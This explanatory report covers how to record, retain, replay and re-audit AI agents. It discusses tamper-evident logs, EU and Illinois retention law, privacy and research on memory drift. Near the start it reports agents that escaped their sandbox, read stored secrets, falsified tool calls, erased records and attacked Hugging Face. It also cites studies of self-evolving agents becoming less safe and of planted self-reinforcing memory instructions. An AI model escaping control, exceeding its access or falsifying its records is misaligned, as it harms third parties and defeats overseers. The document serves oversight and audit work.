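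OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky tool calls, on recordings from the incident and reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This is a sound use of recordings, like checking a new payment rule against old payment orders. But the test doesn't show what the agents would have done after the reviewer blocked them, which matters because they were persistent.

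### Terms of access

OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could cover and agreed on seven questions with them, one of which it had added. It could remove any non-public information from their report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

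Wijk and colleagues also admit to a conflict of interest. They worried that a difficult experience might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and they say this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which decisions were affected, so the report is probably more reliable on counts and dates than on emphasis.

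The investigation was planned as a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data each time. The investigators confirmed that tool calls had been falsified only on the third visit, so a report written after the first would have overstated how trustworthy the transcripts were.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report includes neither the prompt that the agents received nor any code, whereas Hugging Face's own account of the attack gives specific lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI did not respond to a question about the prompt. The investigators summarise the agents' instructions but don't print them either. Outsiders would need that text to rebuild even one agent's context.

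### Defences and the gaps they would have closed

The recorder should run where the agent can't reach it. OpenAI says that agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox on 9 July. On 19 July, other agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool. A recorder on the same machine, or even elsewhere in the same company's network, may therefore be within reach. The safest design lets the agent's machine add entries to a log stored elsewhere, but not read, change or delete them. To catch falsified tool calls, the recorder also has to note from outside the virtual machine which command ran, instead of accepting the result that the machine reports.

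A hash-chained log makes later changes visible. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, and hᵢ is the hash stored with entry i. The invoice run crossed 23 boundaries, so its log would have 23 entries. If someone altered the ninth, its hash and every later hash would change. But someone who controls the whole file can recompute those 15 hashes in well under a second, and cutting off the last few entries leaves a shorter chain that still looks valid. A chain also can't detect an entry that was false when the recorder wrote it.

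The firm can fix the recomputing and cutting problems by sending the latest hash to a third party, such as the insurer, as the run proceeds. A hash made with the common SHA-256 method is only 32 bytes long and reveals almost nothing about the log. The third party can then prove that a log has changed or lost entries, but it can't restore the original without a full copy.

An agent can't easily alter another service's logs unless it breaks into that service too, as these agents did. Even so, such logs helped link OpenAI's side of the incident to the break-in at Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. It also reported that its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package store and the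 same outside storage account.

| Gap in the record | Recorder out of the agent's reach | Hash chain alone | Third party's copy | Other services' logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages erased on 6 July | Would have kept them | No help | Full copy keeps them; a hash only proves the loss | Little help |
| Activity lost in container resets | Would have kept it | No help, since the restored log is a valid chain | Full copy keeps it; a hash only proves the loss | Show only what reached the service |
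| No times for single actions | Would have stamped each one | Gives the order, not the time | Shows the latest time an entry could have been written | Give times for actions that reached the service |
| Falsified tool calls | Catches them if it records the command that ran | No help | No help | Catch them if the real or the claimed command involved the service |
| Possible edits to the board before 20 July | Would have kept the originals | Catches careless edits only | Proves any edit to entries it covers | Little help |

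None of these would have prevented the problem with the first 285 transcripts, which were real but the wrong sample. To prevent that, the third party needs a list of every run, made before anyone knows which runs matter. The purchasing firm could send its insurer one line for each run of the assistant, with the start time and the final hash. If the firm later hands over 40 runs from the month of the bad payment and the insurer's list has 41 for that month, the insurer knows which one to ask for.

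## How long records are kept and who may replay them

The firm may have lawfully deleted the recording of the missing run, either on a schedule or because someone named in it asked for deletion. Few laws set a minimum period for keeping an AI system's records, and these laws require much less than is needed to replay a run.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its requirements on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or identify people from a distance by their faces. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and major modifications, and help the provider (the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name) and the deployer (the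 organisation that uses it) monitor how it works.

The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, any input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. An auditor could use them to examine a false match but not a missed one, because they don't have to include inputs that produced no match. The reference database is the closest equivalent to an agent's retrieval corpus, but the article is unclear about whether the log must contain the database or only name it.

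For other high-risk systems, people have to work out for themselves what the records should contain. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging each output with its details and giving every dataset a unique identifier. An identifier shows which version of a dataset a system used but doesn't preserve that version. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that where people and AI work together, even logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough, because many failures come from unclear roles and lapses in oversight. If a bookkeeper had approved the bad payment, a log of tool calls wouldn't show whether she had noticed the new account number.

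Deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can override this minimum. The duty applies only to logs under the deployer's control, so a company that rents an agent may have few to keep. Article 19 covers the logs that providers keep.

None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product-safety laws. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which lists the amendments, shows no change to the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26. Most systems in use before those dates are exempt unless someone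 significantly changes their design. The provision doesn't address agents that rewrite their own notes every day, which could come to behave very differently without a significant design change.

The Omnibus attributes the delay partly to the late preparation of technical standards. It also requires the Commission to request further standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product laws together, and to issue guidelines that cover Articles 12 and 26. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where equivalent product laws allow it to limit certain duties, which could include those in Articles 12 and 19. The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" under other emerging technologies in its codes for the bodies that will assess high-risk systems.

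The EU's AI Office has a stronger power over the systems it supervises directly. It can order a company to give access to a system and to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to check compliance. The order could cover a memory store or snapshot that still exists when it arrives. The Office can penalise an infringement up to five years after it happens, but a deployer could lawfully delete the logs after six months.

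In the United States, Illinois's AI safety law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes beyond those of California and New York by requiring a yearly independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement from 2028 to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor checks whether the company follows its published plan and the Act's other rules on managing catastrophic risk, and may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for this. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

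The company has to keep the unredacted audit report, but not the materials that the auditor examined. A second auditor could therefore read what kind of evidence the first one saw without being able to examine it. DLA Piper (2026) adds that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. After a critical safety incident, the company has 72 hours to report the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. The Act doesn't require the company to preserve the agent's logs or state.

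| Rule | Who it binds | What they must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Event logs under their control | Six months |
| AI Act, Article 75a | Companies that the AI Office supervises | Data and documents that the Office orders them to keep | None stated |
| Illinois, Section 10(d) | Large frontier developers | The unredacted audit report | As long as they deploy the model, plus five years |
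| Illinois, Section 10(g) | Frontier developers | Information they redact from published documents | Five years |

None of these rules requires anyone to keep an agent's memory store, the documents it retrieved or a state that an auditor could restore, unless the AI Office orders it. The machine-parts firm probably falls outside all of them, because paying supplier invoices isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses and the firm doesn't train models. Its insurer would have to write retention and access terms into the policy.

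### When someone asks for deletion

The recording of the invoice run contains names and phone numbers from the two emails, the supplier's bank details and any information about people in the assistant's notes. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, companies may keep personal data only as long as they need it, and people can ask them to erase it. There are exceptions, including for data that a company needs for a legal claim or must keep under another law. The Omnibus confirms that the GDPR still applies to data handled under the AI Act.

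The firm could therefore probably refuse to erase the invoice run while its claim is open, but it would find it harder to justify keeping the uneventful runs. The assistant makes 41 runs a month, or 492 a year. Suppose the auditor reports that it paid a wrong account in one of them. Checking that rate of 1 in 492 requires the other 491 recordings, most of which mention people who have nothing to do with the dispute. If the firm erases 30 of these at the request of a supplier's employee, an insurer who sees only the rest can tell only that the assistant paid a wrong account in 1 to 31 runs, or 0.2% to 6.3% of them.

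The insurer could replay the runs before the firm erases them, score them with its own program and sign a statement of the result. Anyone who doubted the result later could no longer reproduce it and would have to rely on the signed statement.

Erasing one email also means finding every copy of it. If the assistant read the email in its fourth tool call and then made eight more model requests, the text is in the saved result and in each of those requests, for a total of nine copies. The auditor's 200 forks contain at least 200 more, and the assistant may have copied a phone number from the email into a note.

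### What the auditor loses when the firm keeps less

The recorder can redact sensitive text before it saves anything, and it should always remove passwords and access keys. The auditor doesn't need them, because the harness normally adds them after the model has written its request, and a replay from saved answers never contacts the bank.

Account numbers are harder to redact because the model read them. If the recorder blanks them out, nobody can tell that the assistant paid a new account. If it instead always replaces the old number with ACCOUNT-1 and the false one with ACCOUNT-2, the auditor can still see the switch and trace it to the web page, but cannot tell whether the two numbers differed by a single digit. The auditor also cannot recompute how close the model came to choosing the old account, because the placeholders are different tokens. Any forks would test the assistant on an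 invoice with placeholders where the account numbers had been. Redaction is permanent, so a rule that removes too much may destroy evidence before anyone knows it matters.

If a firm keeps a hash of a text and deletes the text itself, the auditor can still verify a copy that somebody else holds. For example, the insurer could hash the supplier's copy of an email and compare the result with the stored hash. The recorder would have to hash the body of the email separately, because mail servers change the headers in transit. If no other copy exists, the hash proves almost nothing. A hash can give away a short value, such as an eight-digit account number, which has only 100 million possibilities. An ordinary computer can hash them all in a minute or so. To prevent this, the recorder can add a salt, a long random number, before hashing, and the firm can delete the salt along with the text.

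Salted hashes also allow the firm to erase an entry without breaking a hash-chained log. Each link can cover the entry's hash instead of the entry itself:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, H(saltᵢ, entryᵢ))

If the firm deletes an entry and its salt but keeps the inner hash, the insurer can still verify the rest of the chain. It can see where the firm removed an entry, but not what the entry contained.

Encryption doesn't hinder an auditor until a deletion request arrives. The firm encrypts each document with a separate key and stores the keys elsewhere. When it destroys a key, every encrypted copy of that document becomes unreadable, including those in backups and in the insurer's files. A replay then stops at the first answer it can't read. A firm could destroy a key to get rid of damaging evidence and blame a deletion request. The insurer could hold duplicate keys, but then each deletion would need its cooperation,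 and the firm would have to trust it with all the encrypted documents. Destroying a key also doesn't remove text that an auditor has already decrypted and copied into a report.

With supervised access on site, the auditor can read and replay everything but take away only results. This guards well against leaks but doesn't help someone who wants their data erased, because the firm still has it. The auditor also depends on the firm's machines and goodwill, and may not be able to return if questions come up later, as the investigators of the July incident found.

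For the purchasing assistant, a sensible combination would be to drop the credentials, encrypt the rest, send salted hashes to the insurer as each run ends, and allow replays on the firm's premises.

### A year of records

Storage is a smaller obstacle than privacy. Suppose the context starts at 8,000 tokens and grows by 2,500 with each reply and tool result, at four bytes per token. With a starting context of B tokens, growth of d per call and n calls, the saved requests add up to

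nB + d·n(n − 1)/2

tokens. For the invoice run that is 261,000 tokens, or about 1 megabyte. The last request alone has 35,500 tokens and contains almost everything in the others, so storing each piece of text once would take about a seventh of the space. It would also leave the email in one place instead of nine. The saving grows with the length of the run. At the same rates, a 200-call run would take 205 megabytes with every request saved in full and 2 megabytes with each piece stored once, if the harness never shortened the context.

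The table covers 492 runs. The sizes are assumptions, and the firm copies its systems once per run, before the payment.

| Record | Assumed size | Full copy every run | Changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model requests and replies, with tool results | 1 MB per run | 0.5 GB | 0.07 GB |
| Web pages with images and scripts | Four pages of 3 MB, one of them new or changed | 5.9 GB | 1.5 GB |
| Ledger export | 200 MB, with little growth | 98 GB | 0.2 GB |
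| Mailbox export | 10 GB, plus 2 GB of new mail over the year | 5,400 GB | 12 GB |
| Machine's disk | 20 GB, with 50 MB changed between runs | 9,800 GB | 45 GB |
| Total | | About 15,000 GB | About 59 GB |

The disk and the mailbox take up most of the storage whether the firm keeps full copies or only changes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, full copies would cost about $300 a month by the end of the year, and changes alone about $1. The firm could save more by dropping the disk snapshots and keeping the harness's container image with a copy of the memory store. A store of 3,000 notes, each with 1 kilobyte of text and a 6-kilobyte vector, takes up 21 megabytes, so a full copy before every run would add up to about 10 gigabytes a year.

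The mailbox is the most private part of the record, since most of its messages have nothing to do with any payment. Exporting only the supplier's messages would protect everyone else's privacy much better, but a fork that searched for other mail would find nothing. The firm could instead keep full mailbox exports for three months, long enough for most suppliers to complain about a missing payment, and keep the recordings and hashes for several years. Once a payment is in dispute, the firm should suspend the deletion schedule for that run.

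### Who may run the agent again

Who may run a restorable agent is a separate question from whether to keep one. Developers have good reasons to be cautious, and the Illinois Act accepts several as grounds for restricting an auditor, including trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. A recording of a successful break-in lists the working commands in order, and someone with a snapshot and a live model could try variations until one worked on another target. The record may also contain the developer's instructions and the model's full reasoning, which a competitor could use to train its own model. Customers whose emails appear in a session agreed to use a product and may not want strangers rerunning their conversations.

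An outside auditor can argue that reading the transcript isn't enough. A transcript of the invoice run would show that the assistant had read the supplier's note, but only the forks showed that the note raised wrong payments from 2% to 34%. If only the developer can run forks, it also decides which explanations to test, and it has an interest in some of them failing.

The developer mostly objects to copies leaving its control, but an auditor may not need copies. The auditor needs to choose the snapshot, the change and the scoring rule, and could then run the forks on the developer's machines and take away only a count, such as 34 out of 100, which discloses very little. Privacy is a strong objection when the sessions belong to customers, but a much weaker one for internal tests that involve no customers. Computing cost is a fair objection to thousands of forks, but not to a few hundred short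 ones.

The harder problem with this compromise is that the developer could serve saved replies or a different model. Before the visit, the developer could deposit hashes of its snapshots with a third party so the auditor can check that nobody has altered the snapshots. In a few extra forks, the auditor could add a random number to the context and ask the model to repeat it, which a saved reply couldn't do. To detect a substituted model, the auditor would need to compare its replies with ones the auditor had collected earlier.

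Current law doesn't clearly give an auditor the right to restore an agent and rerun it. The "materials" in the Illinois Act might include a restorable agent or only documents. Because the audit concerns compliance with the Act, a developer could argue that no rerun is "reasonably necessary". The Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations, so an insurer that was refused access couldn't take the company to court under it. The AI Office has broader power because it can get access to the AI system itself, and it may appoint outside auditors. But those auditors might find only the agent's current state unless the Office had already ordered the company to keep the earlier one.

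The firm can settle part of this by contract, giving its insurer the right to replay any disputed run and to start forks from the firm's snapshots. It can't promise the same access to the hosted model, because even a provider that preserves its old weights may not let outsiders run them.

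## Whether a finding still holds after the agent's memory has changed

The insurer that pays for the misdirected invoice also has to decide whether to cover the assistant next year. By then the assistant will have made another 492 runs and saved notes from many of them. Those notes could change its behavior, so the auditor's findings may no longer apply even if they were accurate at the time of the audit.

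### Findings that expire and findings that don't

Nothing an assistant stores later can make a finding about one past run false, such as "The assistant paid the wrong account on the 12th." Anyone who has the record can check it again. *EnvOS* (2026), a system for testing agents whose surroundings change while they work, reports such a check. A second scoring program, which shared no code with the original, re-scored 76 archived test runs and contradicted none of the earlier verdicts. It left 46 points undecided, all in runs by two weak scripted agents that had produced nothing to check.

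A finding can be wrong from the start even if it is recorded with a date. In one *EnvOS* test case, the agent finished before the change it was supposed to notice had happened, but a scorer that checked only the outcome passed it.

The finding that 34 of 100 copies paid the wrong account when the note was present remains true of the snapshot, model and web page tested. It predicts how today's assistant will behave only while those conditions still hold.

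The finding "The auditor found no wrong payments" is the most likely of the three to stop holding when the assistant's memory changes. One case is enough to show that a failure can happen, but a claim that it doesn't happen has to hold in every situation the assistant will meet, and each new note can create a situation that nobody tested.

### What 300 clean tests establish

Suppose the auditor tests the assistant on 300 invoices and it pays the right account every time. If it fails each test with probability *p*, independently, it passes all 300 with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest *p* that still gives a 5% chance of a clean result is

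p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer. A 1% failure rate would still mean about five wrong payments in 492 runs. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 clean tests.

The calculation assumes that the 300 invoices are a random sample of those the assistant will receive. If the auditor instead ran 30 invoices ten times each, the sample would be only 30 invoices. A fault that affects 5% of invoices would have a 21% chance of affecting none of the 30.

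All 300 tests also started from the same memory store, so they cover only one state of the memory. Suppose the auditor ran them in April on invoices with altered bank details, when the memory note on the supplier still had a line instructing the assistant to phone before accepting any such change. The assistant phoned every time. By the end of September, two consolidations had removed that line, and forks with the shortened note paid the wrong account 34 times in 100. Nobody had changed the model, the code or the instructions.

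### Separating memory from everything else that changes

Counting an agent's failures month by month doesn't show what its memory contributes. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Unsafe replies accumulated over the 20 months of messages, both for the agent with memory and for a version without it. The emails had become more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

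To isolate the memory, the team kept the test questions fixed and varied only the amount of stored history.

1. Reset the agent and empty its memory.
2. Feed it the first ℓ interactions from the stream, then freeze the memory.
3. Run a fixed probe set against the frozen memory in read-only mode, so that the probes leave no notes behind.
4. Run the same probes with the same model and settings but no memory.
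5. Repeat with a larger ℓ.

A probe counts as a memory-induced violation if the reply with memory is unsafe, the reply without memory is safe, and the unsafe content matches something in the retrieved notes. For a memory design *a*, the violation rate after ℓ interactions is

q_a(ℓ) = (1/|T|) · Σ U_a(x, ℓ), summed over every probe x in T.

T is the set of probes, and U_a(x, ℓ) is 1 if the agent's memory causes a violation and 0 otherwise. If 12 of 40 probes result in such violations, the violation rate is 0.30.

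The formula counts the unsafe replies that memory causes but not those it prevents. U is 0 when memory prevents one, so a memory that prevented as many violations as it caused would still score above zero. An auditor should therefore also compare the total rates of unsafe replies with and without memory. In 855 pairs of replies that a human annotator checked, 177 replies with memory were unsafe, compared with 83 without, so memory did net harm in that sample.

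### Eight memory designs compared

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight designs on simulated emails to a medical practice and to a university registrar, about 4,000 interactions each, and on Enron mailboxes. None of the simulated senders was trying to trick the agent. Typical violations were giving one person's details to another, repeating an outdated fact, or making a promise without authority. In one example, the memory software had merged £15,000 and £25,000 severance payments into a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

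The team ran 40 probes after every 200 interactions. The table shows the five designs whose rates on the simulated emails they describe. They scored each design from 0 to 1 by reading its code and retrieval logs, without looking at the safety results.

| Design | What it does | Preference for recent notes | Search by meaning | Summaries among retrieved notes | Violation rate as memory grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
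| Long-term memory | Keeps everything and returns the most similar notes | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | Rose to about 0.3–0.5 |
| Generative Agents | Ranks notes by age, importance and similarity | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.15 | Rose to about 0.3–0.5 |
| Self-Controlled Memory | Stores each item with a summary | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Rose to about 0.3–0.5 |
| MemTree | Files notes in a tree whose upper branches summarise the lower ones | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | Rose to about 0.3–0.5 |
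| Short-term memory | Keeps only the latest items | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Stayed at about 0.1–0.2 |

The researchers attribute the differences to how widely a design searches and how often it returns summaries. Their own scores support the first explanation better, since long-term memory returned no summaries and its rate still climbed. They also describe Generative Agents as a design that often returns summaries, although they scored it only 0.15 because its searches mostly return original text.

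They then checked whether the order of the interactions mattered. Shuffling the history in blocks of 50 left the upward trend largely intact, and shuffling every interaction did not remove it, though MemTree's rate fell substantially. They conclude that the trend comes mostly from the accumulated content. This suggests that auditors can use the amount of stored history to measure how much an agent has changed since its audit.

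### How much weight the rates can bear

The figures of 0.3 to 0.5 come from a harder set of emails, each of which had led at least one design to produce a violation in a pilot run. Al-Tawaha and colleagues warn against reading these rates as frequencies in ordinary use. They also tested a random sample of harmless emails, and report the same upward trend there at lower rates. If the pilot agents already had long memories, selecting emails this way would also have steepened the curves, because it would favour emails that lead to violations only when the memory is long.

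The safety judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled too many cases as memory-induced. The human annotator upheld only 81 of its 161 labels and found no cases it had missed. On the registrar emails the annotator upheld 29%, so a measured rate of 0.4 there might actually be about 0.12. The team acknowledges that the rates are upper limits.

They also argue that the judge's mistakes can't have created the upward trend, because none of the kinds of mistake they found depends on how much the agent has stored. Their audit gives some reason to doubt this. The judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe replies written without memory and 16.5% of those written with it. If the presence of retrieved notes causes that increase, more notes or more confusing ones might raise the rate further. The team doesn't report how many mistakes the judge made at each memory length.

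A second experiment needs no judge, so it avoids this problem. The researchers tested two coding agents, OpenClaw and SecLaw, which store their memory in plain text files. They planted unique fake passwords in the agents' environment and counted a violation whenever one appeared in a reply, a file the agent wrote or a log of its tool calls. Each of the 20 probes came with one of the agent's own workflow notes, which led to the exposure. They left that note unchanged and surrounded it with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of routine developer conversation.

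Violations increased with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest rise and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw. If each probe ran once, those rates are 2 and 6 exposures out of 20, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four. The difference between platforms would then be less well supported than the upward trend they share. No agent pointed out that it was exposing a password.

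The dangerous note was the same at every memory length. An auditor could judge the purchasing assistant's note about a supplier safe, later confirm from its hash that nobody had edited it, and still be wrong about what the assistant would do with it once memory held 500 newer notes.

### Agents that learn from their own work

Some agents store lessons as well as records. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls an agent self-evolving when its own experience updates something it will reuse, such as its memory, tool definitions or even weights. According to the survey, this adaptation can change an agent's safety even without an attack.

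Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested agents that store lessons in an external memory while their weights stay fixed. The attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, rose after the agents practised on harmless web and household tasks. This happened for all seven models on all three benchmarks.

The longer context might have caused the rise, regardless of its content. To test this, the team removed the stored lessons and lengthened the standing instructions by the same amount. These results are from BrowserART, a set of harmful requests to agents that operate a web browser.

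| Model | Before practice | After practice | Longer instructions instead of lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Retrieving more lessons at a time made the agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless. The extra length explains little of the change. The lessons described how to carry out tasks and rarely when to decline them, which seems to have made the agents more willing to act.

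Zhao and colleagues repeated the measurement every 20 steps in the household simulation. The rate rose sharply in the early steps and then stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. In longer runs of around 800 steps, safety continued to decline. They say that initially safer models deteriorated less. This is true in percentage points, but in one of their comparisons the relative increase was about 35% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 17% to 23%) and Qwen3-235B (from 39% to 53%).

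When the agents' experience also included refusals of harmful tasks, the attack success rate rose much less, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks. A retest with only dangerous requests would therefore show an improvement even though the agent had become less useful. The purchasing assistant's probe set should include legitimate changes of bank details that the assistant ought to accept after a phone call.

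Deliberately planted memories are even harder for a probe set to catch. *Zombie Agents* (2026) describes injected instructions that keep control of a self-evolving agent by reinforcing themselves. An attacker can also plant a note that targets a single supplier. Random test invoices could easily miss it, just as random requests can miss a targeted change in a tool. A fixed probe set that left out that supplier would miss it at every retest.

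### Findings that survive new memories

Some findings about an agent with memory stay valid for longer than others. The short-term design's curve stayed flat because the agent discards old notes, so it has about as much history at its thousandth interaction as at its hundredth. For stronger models such as Opus, the increases were small. An auditor who has measured a flat curve at several memory lengths has more reason to trust an old finding than one who tested a single length.

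Behaviour that the harness enforces doesn't depend on the assistant's notes. If the payment tool rejects any account outside an approved list, it will do so regardless of what the assistant has read or remembered. A finding that the tool rejects these accounts holds until someone changes the code or the list, so the auditor should check that the assistant can't edit the list.

Findings that rest mainly on the model's weights, such as whether the model can read a scanned invoice, still hold after most memory changes, but they may not hold under a new harness. In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 155 tasks with tampered files, scripts or memories, and found that the pattern of failures varied with the pairing of model and harness.

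Replacing the model also affects some memories much more than others. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, followed ten memory systems over 50 to 200 sessions, in more than 400 runs. At each checkpoint the agent answered fixed questions from its memory without changing it, and a program scored the answers against a key. They replaced the model partway through some runs and compared each of these with a matching run that kept the old model. Memories that a model maintains by rewriting them lost facts when the new model took over, while stores that mainly retrieve notes were barely affected. Accuracy tended to fall over time even without a replacement, at a rate that depended on the system.

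When its provider announces a new model, a firm can make the same comparison by running the probe set on the same memory snapshot with both models while both are available. This separates the effect of the new model from the effect of the notes saved since the audit.

### When the world changes and the notes don't

A finding can also stop holding while the memory store is unchanged. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave agents notes on a frozen lake, marking each square of an 8-by-8 grid as safe or dangerous. They then turned some safe squares into holes and some holes into ice, which made about 14% of the notes false. The agents had to cross the lake with both the old notes and a complete, accurate description of the current grid in their context.

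GPT-4o walked into a hole in 74.4% of attempts with the old notes and 28.0% with no notes, so it often followed the old notes instead of the current grid. When a model first compared the notes with the current grid and removed those that conflicted, this rate fell to 31.6%. Using the researchers' labels to remove exactly the right notes brought no further significant improvement. The check was much less reliable when the grid was a picture instead of text, and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 were all worse at spotting false notes in pictures.

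The purchasing assistant faces the same risk when a supplier really moves to a new bank. Every note would still match its hash, but the assistant might pay the closed account because a note gives the old number. A finding about payments to that supplier therefore depends on the supplier's circumstances as well as the assistant's memory.

### When to test again

The firm can choose among several rules for renewing a finding.

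| What starts a retest | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The calendar | Every three months | A harmful note saved the day after the last test |
| New memory | Every 200 interactions | A single important change, or a change in the outside world |
| A known event | A new model, a consolidation of notes, a supplier's new bank details | Changes that nobody announces |
| A monitor of retrieved notes | The notes for a task resemble ones that led to violations | Failures that don't come from notes |

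A schedule that sets retests by date is easy to write into an insurance policy, but it treats busy and idle agents alike. Scheduling retests by the number of new interactions better matches the exposure that Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured. At 41 runs a month, the assistant would take almost five months to reach 200. Because the self-evolving agents changed most in their early steps, a firm that deploys an assistant with an empty memory should retest it more often at first.

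Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that runs after the agent retrieves its notes but before it writes a reply. It compares the people and details in the request with those in the notes, looks at how old and how similar the notes are, and predicts whether the reply will be a violation. Its recall, the share of violations it flagged, was 0.970 on the medical emails and 0.984 on the registrar emails. Its F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, were only 0.692 and 0.573, implying that roughly 54% and 40% of the cases it flagged were violations.

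In ordinary use the precision would be much lower, because violations would be rarer. If 30% of the medical test cases were violations, the monitor must have flagged about 35% of the harmless ones. If only 1% of the purchasing assistant's runs led to violations, a monitor with the same error rates would flag 36% of all runs, or about 15 a month, and about 97% of the alarms would be false. The firm couldn't afford a full retest after each one. It could instead record the share of runs being flagged at the time of the audit and retest when that share clearly rises.

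A retest of 40 probes with no failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 7%. Reconfirming an earlier finding that the rate is below 1% takes 300 new probes with no failures. Forty probes are better at catching a new fault. If a new note causes failures on 5% of inputs, they will reveal it 87% of the time, but if it affects 1% of inputs, they will reveal it 33% of the time. Frequent retests also produce false alarms. If each retest has a 5% chance of a false alarm, twelve monthly retests of an unchanged assistant have a 46% chance of producing at least one.

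When a retest finds a fault, the firm needs to know which part of the memory to repair. Zhu and colleagues ask an agent the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent uses its own notes and its own search. In the second, it keeps its own notes, but a perfect search returns every note relevant to the answer, including misleading ones. In the third, it receives the relevant passages of the original history instead of notes. If the phone instruction reappeared with the perfect search, the assistant's ranking rule would be at fault. If it reappeared only in the original history, the consolidation had dropped it. If the assistant paid the wrong account even when given the original instruction, better notes wouldn't help.

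### What an audit can guarantee when facts change at random

The facts may change before testing is finished. In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) analyzed this problem for agents that store answers to avoid repeating the reasoning. In their analysis, each stored answer stays right until the facts behind it change at a random time, after which the agent keeps giving the outdated answer. A checker marks some of the answers right or wrong, and the agent may rely on a stored answer only after it has passed enough checks.

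The number of checks depends on how much risk the firm accepts and how similar a good answer and a bad one look. Suppose a trustworthy answer is right with probability r₁, an untrustworthy one with probability r₀, and the firm accepts a chance δ of trusting a bad one. The number of checks is about

n = ln(1/δ) / KL, where KL = r₁ ln(r₁/r₀) + (1 − r₁) ln((1 − r₁)/(1 − r₀)).

KL measures how much one check reveals on average. To tell an assistant that pays correctly 99% of the time from one that pays correctly 95% of the time, with δ at 5%, KL is 0.0247 and n is about 121 checks. If the firm checks all 41 payments each month, this takes about three months. If the relevant facts change at random times, once a year on average, the assistant is past its testing period 78% of the time. This falls to 61% if they change every six months on average, and to 5% if they change every month.

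Zhou and colleagues proved that, when the accepted risk is small, no safe method can do appreciably better, whether or not someone announces the changes. In their setting, the limit is most severe for questions that come up rarely. If the firm tested each supplier separately, a supplier it pays twice a month would need five years of checks, and the supplier's bank details or the note about it would probably change before then.

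The theorem covers stored answers that a checker can mark right or wrong, so it applies to a whole purchasing assistant only by analogy. It still shows that the firm has to decide which memory changes matter, for example a new or rewritten note about a supplier's bank details, and accept the risk that an apparently irrelevant note matters too. If every new note counted as a change, testing would restart after almost every run and never finish.

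When a change does count, evidence from before it shouldn't carry over. In the method Zhou and colleagues recommend, each notice of a change cancels the stored answer and restarts the test at a stricter level. The *j*-th test uses δⱼ = 6δ/(π²j²), and these levels never add up to more than δ, however many restarts there are. With δ at 5%, the first test allows a 3% risk and the tenth only 0.03%, so the tenth needs more than twice as many checks. Frequent changes therefore add to the firm's work in two ways, because each one discards old evidence and raises the amount of new evidence needed.

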